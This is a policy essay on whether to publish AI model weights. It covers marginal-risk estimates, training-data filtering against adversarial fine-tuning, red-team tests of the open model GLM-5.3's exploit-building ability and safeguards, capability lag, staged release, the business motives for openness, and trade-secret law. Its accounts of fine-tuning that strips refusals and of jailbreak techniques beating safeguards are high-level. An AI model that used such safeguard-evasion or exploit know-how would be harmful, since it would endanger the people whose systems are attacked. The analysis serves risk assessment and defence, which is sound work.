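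So gpt-oss added little because other companies had already published models that were nearly as good as experts on this test. Each of those models could also be said to add little compared with the rest, which is a real example of the problem of small steps. OpenAI's comparison with o3 helps a little, because it ties the decision to a fixed level of danger as well as to what competitors have published. But the margin was small. Two days after gpt-oss, OpenAI released GPT-5 and treated its reasoning version as High for biology.

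The design has two strengths. OpenAI has excellent training tools and knows its own model, so most attackers in August 2025 would have done worse. A test of the unmodified model would have mostly measured its tendency to refuse, which an attacker can change.

It also has limits, some of which would apply to any developer that copied the method. Attackers have years to work on published weights, and can use training methods and tools that didn't exist when the developer ran its tests. The result is therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum for what the model may eventually do. A model's score on questions about laboratory problems may also overstate how much it would help someone working in a laboratory, or understate it if that person needs only one missing detail. Finally, the developer has to retrain the older open models in the same way before comparing them with the new one, because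 attackers could retrain those too. Otherwise, the comparison exaggerates what the release adds.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told Canadian legislators that tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that, after extensive tests of its closed model Claude Opus 4.6, it still couldn't confidently rule out that the model might help moderately resourced state programmes with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could keep watching how people used Opus 4.6, but the developer of an open model has to accept that uncertainty permanently.

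### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

The estimate would be much lower if a developer could build safeguards that attackers couldn't remove. Most attempts have added safeguards after the main training, and those safeguards haven't lasted. Stephen Casper, who researches such safeguards, says in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that current defences fail after just dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning. A step is one small adjustment of the weights, and a normal training run has many thousands of steps.

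In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from a model's training data so that it never learned much about the subject, instead of teaching it to refuse questions about it. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered data, and then fine-tuned them on biothreat-related text, as an attacker might.

The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on such text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by the older methods could take. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, and filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training. Filtering seems to work because fine-tuning can easily restore a suppressed skill but has to teach missing knowledge from the beginning.

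However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt or that it found with a search tool. This matters more as models become agents that routinely search the web, as OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss did. The experimental models were also tiny by current standards. Larger models may work out some of what the filter removed, and wealthy attackers can afford to train on more than 300 million tokens.

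Filtering training data is more practical for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out much specialised virology and still have a useful assistant, but finding a security flaw takes much the same skill as writing and repairing ordinary software. A model trained on no code that could help an attacker would be poor at programming, which customers pay for models to do well.

The best recent evidence is a 2026 preprint that, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk*, found that no current approach withstands all tampering attacks. Durable safeguards can still be worth having if they raise the attacker's costs from a few dollars to a few hundred thousand, because that would exclude most of the people counted in N. A developer that relies on them should state what attack budget they withstood, and for how long.

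### GLM-5.3 and the cyberattack question

In August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that gives the debate about marginal risk a real example. Z.ai described it as almost as good at coding and cybersecurity as the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The Powerful Chinese AI Model Experts Warned About Is Here* (Knight, 2026). *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) adds that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a benchmark of finding known security flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored lower than both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack.

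On 29 September, Anthropic published its own assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines whether GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself and whether its safeguards would stop an attacker from getting it to do so. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to do something the victim's system should prevent, such as running the attacker's commands.

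They concluded that GLM-5.3 has strong abilities of this kind, like Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had given only to selected defenders in April. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. If both models had the same number of attempts, they succeeded about 12 and 14 percent of the time, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

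In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Fasano and colleagues judged that such weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do, though they acknowledged that defenders can use the model too.

The comparison of safeguards matters less than it seems to, because skilled attackers can remove the refusals from any model they download. They could have used GLM-5.3 even if it had refused every harmful request on release day. Better safeguards would mainly have hindered people who lack the skill or patience to remove them, or who use the model through a hosting service. There may be many such people, so safeguards still matter, but publishing a model with these abilities at all has the larger effect.

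The comparison with Mythos Preview shows that GLM-5.3 is very capable, but it doesn't measure marginal risk either, because ordinary criminals couldn't use Mythos Preview. Their alternative was the best earlier open model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, another open-weight model, was better at building exploits than GLM-5.2, the previous leader. For criminals who could have downloaded Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 adds only the capability it has beyond Kimi K3's.

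Anthropic sells access to closed models, and free models of similar ability threaten that business. OpenAI has the same interest, and its president, Greg Brockman, also responded to GLM-5.3 by warning about open models that are good at hacking. Lawfare repeats a claim, which Axios attributed to an unnamed source close to the Trump administration, that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Readers have good reason to compare Anthropic's conclusions with those of testers who don't compete with Z.ai.

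Those testers broadly agree about the model's ability. Fasano and colleagues quote CAISI's 17 September assessment that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In an evaluation published on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

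The security company Irregular ran a harder test, in which the model had to carry out a whole attack in several stages. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but "at least once" is a generous standard. A low success rate may not matter to an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, but it will matter if each failure sets off an alarm.

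### Lambert's reassessment

The most prominent critic of the warnings was Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, he responded with *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He admitted, however, that an open model with Mythos Preview's abilities was a harder case than earlier scares, because the danger to computer systems was real and present.

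On 6 October he went further, arguing that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He expected more security incidents, but thought this would be an acceleration rather than a sudden jump in risk. Blanco also reports that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by that date.

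A run of critical security flaws in widely used software, including the ones in PHP, came later that month, and some called it "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his earlier view but was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" was the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software, and gave more credit to the safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability. He still thought others had exaggerated, citing the podcast host Rob Wiblin's remark that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster".

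Lambert also used an example from Epoch AI, a research organisation, to explain why a capable model doesn't lead straight to disaster. Epoch's staff used GLM-5.3 to make a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox. A criminal would still have to put such a site online, attract victims to it and find a way to profit from the files. This is a fair point, but online fraudsters already attract victims to malicious websites every day, and the exploit was the difficult part for them.

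October's flaws are weak evidence about open models in particular, because researchers found the PHP flaws with closed models and would have found them without GLM-5.3. The lack of known attacks using GLM-5.3 is also weak evidence that publishing its weights added little harm, because attackers have no reason to name the model and Z.ai can't see what people do with their copies. Lambert called the warnings a falsifiable prediction, but they are harder to test because nobody can observe who is using the model. The best available signs are general ones, such as whether less skilled criminals start to use attacks that once required experts.

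A few weeks is also a short time in which to judge the harm, because attackers have to learn the model, build tools around it and choose targets, and some intruders stay hidden for months. Somebody would probably have noticed if GLM-5.3 had enabled an immediate catastrophe, so Lambert's evidence counts against the most extreme predictions. It is much weaker evidence against a steady rise in ordinary break-ins, which Lambert also expected.

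### How a lag gives defenders time

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that the lag was 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) made the most recent systematic measurement for hacking in July 2026. It found a lag of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

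AISI measured the shorter lag on narrow tasks that each test a single skill, and the longer lag on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model must carry out a long attack on its own. CAISI reached a similar result for GLM-5.2, matching it to closed models from December 2025 and February 2026. For GLM-5.3, Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview gives a rough estimate of the lag.

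| Measured by | Open-weight model | Closed model it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 7 months |
| Fasano and colleagues, exploits | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Just under 5 months |

The last row counts from the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had the model earlier. The row also covers only one skill, and Irregular's results suggest that GLM-5.3 is further behind on long attacks.

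During the lag, a closed developer can let defenders use the new ability before attackers get it. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, whose members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Once a maintainer fixes a flaw and users install the fix, GLM-5.3 can no longer exploit it on their systems. All of these steps have to happen before the lag ends, so a five-month lag doesn't protect a hospital that takes eight months to install a fix, even if the flaw was found in a day.

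Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes the same argument about AI systems that might act against people. If closed systems stay about six months ahead of open ones and remain under control, they can provide warning of the danger and help people prepare for it. The essay describes human misuse as more troubling. It also assumes that the six-month lag is stable, but AISI's figures for hacking cast doubt on that.

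Waiting six months to publish a model's weights helps more with repairing software, since millions of computers can install the same fix, than with preventing harm from biological attacks, where it is much less useful. If tests of a closed model showed in January that novices could soon make a dangerous virus, governments would struggle to develop, test and distribute a vaccine by July. A developer could reasonably publish a model that is good at hacking once the main software flaws have fixes, but withhold one with comparable biological abilities for years.

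The lag also affects how a developer should judge its own release. The first open model to reach a dangerous ability ends the defenders' head start, while the second adds little danger. A company about to be first may argue that a competitor would publish an equivalent model soon anyway. If the company is right and the competitor is two months away, its release brings the danger forward by two months. That does less harm than a permanent increase in danger would, but two months can be a large part of a five-month head start. The competitor can use the same argument to justify publishing sooner, and if several companies do so, the lag shrinks.

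### Releasing in stages

A developer can lengthen the head start by delaying the release of its weights. Z.ai did this briefly with GLM-5.3, a 320-billion-parameter model. It first gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with these partners. The licence lets anyone use the model for nearly any purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws, and have set no end date for that rule.

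Two weeks is long enough to run a set of tests and perhaps find some alarming results, but it is very short for fixing what the partners find, given that Glasswing's members had months. Anthropic's later tests also suggest that the developer didn't have strong safeguards in place after the two weeks. A short delay is still better than none if the developer is prepared to extend it. If the release date is fixed regardless of the results, the partners can do little more than prepare for the release.

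A more careful developer could publish the weights last, after offering the model only through its own service, first to vetted partners, then to registered customers, and then to the public if monitoring found no serious misuse.

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system along these lines, in which developers release weights only when they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks, so the burden of proof falls on the company that wants to publish. Supporters of open models can object that nobody will ever prove a general-purpose model safe, and that a strict version of the rule would therefore keep every leading model closed indefinitely. The usual answer is to ask for evidence about particular dangers, such as whether a retrained copy helps a novice with biology, and to allow the release of ordinary models with little delay.

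Staging also produces evidence that laboratory tests can't. After a model has served millions of people for six months, its developer knows what they tried to do with it and which refusals stopped them. But this record is incomplete, because attackers who expect the weights to be published can wait for them.

### Deciding which attackers to plan for

A developer can't estimate N or p₀ without some idea of who the attackers are. James Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* (completed at Tsinghua University in June 2026 and released more widely in August) argues that companies often don't say which attackers they have in mind. It proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

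These attributes can reverse the result of a test. Suppose a model helps a trained microbiologist with a laboratory and two years, but doesn't help a chemistry student with $3,000 and a summer. A developer would call the model safe if it tested only the student and dangerous if it tested only the microbiologist. Zhang wants developers to specify the attacker before the test, as medical researchers register a trial before they collect data. Otherwise, a company that dislikes a result can change its choice of attacker afterwards.

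The choice of test also depends on the attacker being considered. Automated benchmarks are cheap but measure the model alone. Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, is more informative about skilled attackers than about beginners. In an uplift trial, one group attempts a task with the model and another without it. This comes closest to measuring p₁ − p₀ directly, but it is slow and expensive, and for the worst attacks researchers have to substitute a harmless task.

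In November 2026, Tse and colleagues extended this to the whole release decision. Their framework uses "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings that call for stronger measures. To judge how close a model is to a line, a developer considers where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could cope with an attack.

Their main change for open weights is to make the warnings more sensitive. A developer can tolerate a somewhat dangerous ability in a closed service because monitoring and bans will stop some misuse. Downloaded weights have no such protection, so the developer should begin extra checks at a lower level of ability. By this reasoning, a company with open and closed versions of the same model could sell access to the closed version and withhold the open one without contradicting itself.

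Z.ai helped to write this framework about three months after it released GLM-5.3. The company evidently sees the danger, but it competes with other Chinese developers who also give their models away. If it holds back a model, one of them may publish something similar. Özcan and colleagues had already pointed out in 2025 that, without a common standard, one company can freely publish a model it has hardly tested, even if another would consider that model too dangerous to publish.

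## Weighing the commercial reasons for secrecy and openness

A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model and then gives it away usually expects to earn the money back some other way. Economists have a fairly simple account of how this can work, and it explains a good deal about which companies publish weights.

### Giving away the complement

Two products are complements if people tend to buy them together, like cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises, so cheaper flights to Miami bring more guests to its hotels. In Joel on Software's *Strategy Letter V* (2002), the programmer Joel Spolsky argued that smart companies therefore try to make their products' complements as cheap as possible. Ideally for them, so many suppliers offer the complement that none can charge much for it. In *Laws of Tech*, Gwern writes that Spolsky probably got the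 idea from a 1999 book by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian.

Spolsky used the rule to explain why large companies were paying programmers to write free software. IBM was becoming a consulting firm, and cheap business software meant more work for consultants. Netscape gave away its web browser to sell server software. Sun Microsystems, a computer maker, was his example of a company getting the strategy wrong. It promoted free software, which should have helped its hardware sales, but it also promoted Java, a system for writing programs that run on any manufacturer's machine. If software were cheap and hardware interchangeable, Sun would have nothing to sell at a good price.

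To apply the rule, an AI company must know which of its assets customers pay for. Nvidia sells chips, and every copy of a model needs chips to run. In August 2026, it released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a small model that companies can use for free. International Business Times' *Nvidia Unveils New Open-Source AI Model* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said free AI means more demand for chips. *Nvidia bets on open models to lift GPU usage* (Liang, 2026) reports that Nvidia also spent $6 billion to license technology from Poolside, an AI developer, and hire about 100 of its engineers. Nvidia can profit from that investment through chip sales even if it never charges for a model.

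### Why Meta kept Instagram's code and published Llama

Zuckerberg gave his fullest commercial explanation in *Mark Zuckerberg*, an April 2024 podcast interview. Patel asked him whether Meta would give away a model that had cost $10 billion to develop, and he said it would as long as this was helping Meta. He said the company publishes a lot of its low-level infrastructure but doesn't tend to publish the code for its products, such as Instagram.

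Zuckerberg's precedent for releasing model weights was the Open Compute Project, in which Meta published the designs of its servers, network switches and data centres. The industry adopted the designs, suppliers made the parts in larger volumes, and prices fell. Zuckerberg said this had saved Meta billions of dollars. He expected Meta to spend tens of billions on AI over time, and perhaps more than $100 billion, so if outsiders worked out how to run its models 10 percent more efficiently, it would again save billions. He added that Meta wouldn't be giving away much of an advantage if competing models were just as good.

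He also wanted independence. Apple had refused to allow some features in Meta's apps, and he didn't want the owners of closed models to have the same power over what Meta could build. This is a good reason for Meta to train its own model, but Meta could have done that without publishing it.

A year later, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg*, he explained that Meta decides to build a model because its own apps need one, and only then decides whether to publish it. Meta therefore pays for training whether or not it publishes, so publishing costs it only what it could have earned by keeping the model to itself. Zuckerberg thought this amount was small, because Meta earned more by using its chips to improve recommendations and advertisements than it would by using them to serve paying developers. Meta offered developers a paid Llama service, but with almost no markup.

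The 10 percent was an illustration, and Zuckerberg gave no evidence that outsiders had saved Meta that much. Meta's competitors would also get any savings, since they can read the same published techniques. Meta could get some of the savings without publishing anything, because a trick for running DeepSeek's models faster may well work on Meta's. The comparison with Open Compute has also weakened. In the 2025 interview, Zuckerberg said that companies he had expected to save money by adopting Llama as a standard had started training their own models instead.

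Publishing Instagram's code would save Meta much less. Few other companies run anything like Instagram, so few outsiders would have a reason to improve the code. Competitors, however, could study how Instagram chooses what to show people. They would still lack Instagram's users, so the loss might be modest, but Meta would get very little in return.

Zuckerberg's explanation for why Meta treats the app and the model differently is based on what Meta sells, so it would hold even if publishing both posed no security risk.

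Meta's commercial case for publishing depends on the model not being what it sells. Zuckerberg said it was possible that "the model ends up being more of the product itself". Publishing would then be a harder decision, because Meta would be turning its own product into a commodity. In 2024 he didn't think Meta was in that position. Earlier in the interview he had also said that Meta wouldn't publish a model if a change in its abilities made that irresponsible. Either concern could lead Meta to stop publishing, and outsiders might find it hard to tell which one had.

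### When the model is the product

Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models. If they published the weights of their best ones, any company with enough chips could sell the same service without having paid for the training.

A hypothetical company sells $20 billion of access to its models a year and spends $10 billion on the computing to provide it, leaving $10 billion for everything else. Suppose it publishes its weights, and outsiders find ways to cut its computing costs by 10 percent, but rival hosts take a quarter of its customers. Sales fall to $15 billion and computing costs to $6.75 billion, leaving $8.25 billion. That is $1.75 billion a year less than before, even if competition doesn't force the company to lower its prices. A company that spends the same $10 billion running a model inside its own free apps would save $1 billion from the same 10 percent cut and lose no sales.

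Several Chinese developers publish their weights even though they sell access to their models. Dina (2026), in *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*, reports that people around the world use models from Moonshot and Z.ai heavily, but that the two companies earn almost nothing when others host the models.

Companies that publish their weights can still earn money from their own services. On 13 August 2026, DeepSeek published new weights for its V4-Pro model under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The same day, it raised its peak price for the model's output from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens, according to Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press. According to leaked notes from an investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that other hosts can't match its costs. Other hosts may have been unable to compete at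 the old price, but the new price is four and a half times as high, so they have much more room to charge less than DeepSeek and still cover their costs.

Z.ai publishes its model weights and still has a growing paid service. It raised its prices by 83 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and use of the service grew by 400 percent. Better models and rising demand for AI may explain the growth, so customers may still be sensitive to price. In 2025 Z.ai earned 74 percent of its 724 million yuan in revenue by installing models on customers' own systems, which is paid work that the free weights complement.

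A model's size also protects its developer's sales. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and ifeng's *中国AI新星谈判美国AI巨头，要分30%收入* (2026) cites analysts who think most businesses can't realistically run it themselves. Those businesses have to pay a company that hosts the model, and Moonshot wants a share of that revenue.

### Charging the companies that host the model

A developer can publish its weights and still use the licence to charge companies that resell the model. This spring and summer, several Chinese developers rewrote their licences, mostly to charge large hosting companies.

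| Model | Who needs a separate agreement with the developer |
|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Hosting businesses, if the whole corporate group takes in more than $20 million in 12 months |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max | Hosting businesses and makers of AI work assistants, if the group takes in more than $50 million |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | The same two kinds of business, whatever their revenue |
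| MiniMax's M3 | Sellers of commercial products that earn more than $20 million a year |
| DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash | Nobody |

Moonshot AI's K3 licence counts all the revenue of a host and its affiliates, including revenue unrelated to K3. Huxiu points out that a start-up earning $19 million a year entirely from hosting models would owe nothing, while a cloud company with $10 billion in revenue would need an agreement before its first sale. Businesses that use K3 only internally are exempt. Willison (2026) notes that under the licence for the earlier Kimi K2, large commercial users only had to display the model's name.

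Interconnected, a technology blog, calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. But Huxiu reports that SiliconFlow, a start-up that is China's largest independent seller of model access, took in about $7.7 million in 2025. So the clause exempts even SiliconFlow but covers the big cloud companies, which is probably what Moonshot intended.

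Alibaba's licence also protects its other products. The "work assistants" it covers are mainly coding and office tools, and the licence lists Alibaba's Qoder and QwenWork as examples. A company can build a translation or shopping app on Qwen3.8-Max for free, but a large company that wants to compete with Qoder has to negotiate with Alibaba. Alibaba publishes a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, without these restrictions, which lets it attract developers with the smaller model and charge for Qwen3.8-Max.

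It isn't clear how much money such licences will bring in. China Economic Review's *China's Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Moonshot wants up to 30 percent of what the three companies earn from K3 on their clouds. The talks were at an early stage in August. According to ifeng, the two sides still had to agree on how to count the tokens that customers use and who could see customers' data. The cloud company DigitalOcean has confirmed a deal with Moonshot that includes help with running the model and early access to the next one. Huxiu concludes that the licences have so far put developers in a position to negotiate, but haven't yet proved to be a source of income.

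Competition limits the licence terms an AI company can demand. In April MiniMax published its M2.7 model under a licence that banned all commercial use without written permission. Two months later it allowed most commercial use of M3. Software developers who dislike a licence can often switch to a similar model under the MIT licence, and switching may take little more than replacing a web address in a program.

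These licences are effective against cloud companies because they advertise what they sell and don't want to be sued. But a criminal who downloads K3 will not sign an agreement with Moonshot. A hosting clause therefore protects some of a developer's revenue but does almost nothing to prevent the misuse described in the previous section.

### What prices and studies show

Open-weight models are cheaper than closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that on 1 September the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on a widely used index and cost 60 percent as much. Mozilla campaigns for openness, but it took the scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester.

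Most American businesses still pay for a few large services. World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) puts three providers' share of US companies' production use of AI services at about 88 percent, though its author works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models and would benefit if that share fell. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, Kulp (2026) found several firms testing open models to save money, but an executive at the consultancy PwC said he didn't yet see clients using them at scale. Closed developers can evidently charge more and keep their customers for now, but the tests show that some customers are looking for alternatives.

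To find out why companies publish at all, Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, studied 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team between July 2023 and October 2025. They scored each model's openness on six features, such as the licence and the disclosure of training data, and counted how many developers built on it each month. They assumed that a company opens a model up to the point where

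cost of a little more openness = short-run gain + long-run gain

A company that publishes a model gains in the short run by selling services to the developers it attracts, and in the long run by learning from those developers, which improves its next model. Jamison and Yu estimate that short-run gains cover less than half the cost, and conclude that companies publish mainly for the long-run gains. Only Alibaba's Qwen had a clearly positive short-run gain, which makes sense because Alibaba can sell cloud services alongside it.

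This conclusion is less certain than it sounds. Nobody can observe the cost of openness directly, so Jamison and Yu chose cost figures that made the companies' actual decisions look sensible. Their method therefore can't distinguish a company that published by mistake from one that expected large future gains. To set the costs, they also assumed that each adopter was worth about 80 times as much in the short run as they later estimated. Every model in their sample had downloadable weights, so the study offers some evidence about generous and restrictive releases, but none about whether publishing weights is more profitable than keeping them secret.

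In a simpler and perhaps more useful result, Jamison and Yu found that the effect of extra openness on adoption was 6.453 − 14.923q, where q is the model's quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect reaches zero at a quality of about 0.43, and the best model in the sample scored 0.575. So openness was associated with more adoption for most models but less for the very best. They suggest that the best models are too big for most developers to run, so being free to download helps less. This fits Alibaba's choice to restrict its largest model and give away a small one.

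Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, looked for the effects of AI releases in the bond market. He studied 47 major releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 open and 24 closed, and tracked the yields on US government bonds from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. A yield is the annual return an investor gets from buying a bond at its current price.

| Releases | Change in the 30-year yield, compared with its trend | Chance of a result this large if releases had no effect |
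|---|---|---|
| Closed | Down 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points | 1 percent or less |
| Open | Up 0.11 to 0.15 points | 4 to 8 percent |
| Difference between the two | 0.27 to 0.30 points | Under 1 percent |

When Björkegren pooled all the releases, the two effects roughly cancelled out. The split did not depend on how good the models were, and among open models it made no clear difference whether the developer was Chinese.

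Björkegren offers several possible explanations. Open models may lead many ordinary companies to borrow for their own AI systems, which would push yields up. Investors may also expect open models to bring faster growth or a greater risk of catastrophe, and in theory either expectation would raise long-term interest rates. Or the release dates may have coincided with other news. The 47 windows add up to more than 1,400 trading days in a period that had fewer than 800, so a typical day falls into about two windows, and the effect of each has to be separated statistically.

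Even if the pattern is real, it concerns the whole economy, so a developer can't use it to judge whether publishing would be profitable. Share prices would be more relevant, but Björkegren found them too noisy to support a conclusion. He discloses that he advises a Microsoft institute on the economics of AI.

### Who gains from which argument

Companies' public arguments about open weights mostly match what they sell.

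| Who | What they sell | What would help them | What they argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | More people running models | Open weights make AI safer and more secure |
| Cloud companies | Hosting | Good models they can rent out cheaply | Customers need a choice of models |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Access to closed models | Fewer free competitors | Some open models are dangerous |
| Reflection and other open-weight developers | Services around their models | Customers who distrust closed suppliers | Depending on a few suppliers is risky |

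The Straits Times' *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026) reports Huang's view that the economy needs open weights to adopt AI safely, and adds that cheaper models could leave more of the revenue for hardware. In *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps*, Ahmed (2026) connects Huang's latest statement, in December, with keeping CUDA relevant. CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and developers who rely on it have a reason to keep buying those chips.

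On the other side, *Jensen Huang backs open-weight AI* (Hsiao, 2026) mentions a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for tighter controls. But OpenAI has also published open weights and signed July's open letter defending them, so a company's products don't fully predict its position. Google and Microsoft sell closed models and also rent computers to people who run open ones, so they can gain from either outcome.

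Commercial motives are not a reason to dismiss all these arguments. If Nvidia would praise open weights whether or not they made anyone safer, its praise is not evidence either way about their safety. Beliefs can also shape commercial interests, because someone who believes that published weights are dangerous is more likely to start or join a company that keeps them secret.

A company's commercial interest in a claim matters less when outsiders can check it. Government testers could download GLM-5.3 and judge its hacking ability, so Anthropic's commercial interest in warning about it matters fairly little. That interest matters much more for Anthropic's count of distillation attempts, because only Anthropic has the records. Similarly, anyone can look up Nvidia's chip prices, but readers can't easily check a cloud company's claim that its customers feel safer with open models.

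Commercial interests also affect what evidence companies leave out. Nvidia has little reason to pay for research into how criminals use downloaded models, and a closed developer has little reason to publicise the defenders who rely on those models. Readers should therefore look for missing evidence as well as check what the companies provide.

Statements that go against a company's interest deserve extra weight. Zuckerberg was promoting Llama 3 when he conceded that Meta's reasons for publishing might not last. Z.ai's call for earlier safety checks on open models also deserves more weight because Z.ai publishes such models.

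## Checking what the law requires of secret and published models

How much a company can earn from a secret depends partly on whether the courts will help when someone takes it. The law also imposes some duties on AI companies, and several of these end when a company publishes its weights.

### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law can protect almost any valuable information, including weights, code and training recipes. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 sets two main conditions. The information must have economic value because other people don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means, and the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. An EU directive from the same year sets much the same conditions. The owner doesn't have to register anything, and protection lasts as long as the information stays secret.

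A closed model's weights easily meet the first condition, since the company's sales depend on keeping them from competitors. The second condition requires much less than the defences that might stop a foreign state. A court would look for measures such as restricted access and confidentiality agreements. If a company was careless and its weights are stolen, the thief can argue in court that they never legally counted as a secret.

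The American act allows independent discovery and reverse engineering, so OpenAI would have no claim against a team that independently worked out how to train a model like o1. Distillation is harder to classify. Studying a model's answers looks like reverse engineering, but the act treats misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret, and Anthropic accuses distillers of fraudulently opening thousands of accounts.

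A company that publishes an asset gives up trade-secret protection for it. Meta can no longer claim Muse Spark Open's weights as a trade secret, but it can still claim the training data and training code it kept private, except for anything outsiders can readily work out from the weights.

The law is less clear-cut for accidental leaks. The act can cover people who learn a secret through somebody's mistake, if they know or should know that it is a secret before they have materially changed their position, for example by building a product on it. A competitor who downloaded Claude Code's source after reading that it had leaked would have difficulty claiming not to have known. But a secret can also lose its protection by spreading too widely. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court overturned an order against a man who had posted a program for unlocking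 DVDs, because so many other people had posted it too. The court accepted that a brief or obscure posting might leave a secret intact. The Claude Code leak was neither brief nor obscure, so Anthropic would probably struggle to claim the designs that readers have since discussed in public as trade secrets.

### Copyright in code and in weights

Copyright doesn't depend on secrecy, so a company whose code leaks can still demand that websites remove the copies. It protects the way the programmers wrote the code, not the ideas behind it, so a competitor may write its own program with the same design. US copyright law has expressly covered computer programs since 1980, but the Copyright Office requires a human author, and code that an AI model wrote with little human direction may get no protection.

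It is unsettled whether copyright covers weights. A training program sets them automatically, without a person choosing any of the numbers. The cost of training doesn't make them copyrightable, because the US Supreme Court ruled in *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, that hard work alone isn't enough for copyright. A developer could reply that its staff's creative choices about the data and training shaped the weights, much as a photographer's choices shape a picture. This argument is weaker than it is for photographs, because photographers have a fair idea of what the picture will look like, while engineers can't predict any of the numbers.

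Whether copyright covers model weights matters a great deal for licences. If it covers Kimi K3's weights, Moonshot can sue any cloud company that hosts the model without the agreement the licence requires. If it doesn't, the licence is only a contract, which binds companies that accepted it but perhaps not a company that got the weights from somebody else.

If a closed model's weights were stolen and spread as widely as those of the first Llama models, trade-secret law would no longer help the developer much against the people who download them, and copyright might not help either. The developer could still sue the thief, who may be unknown, abroad or unable to pay.

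### California's duty to protect unreleased weights

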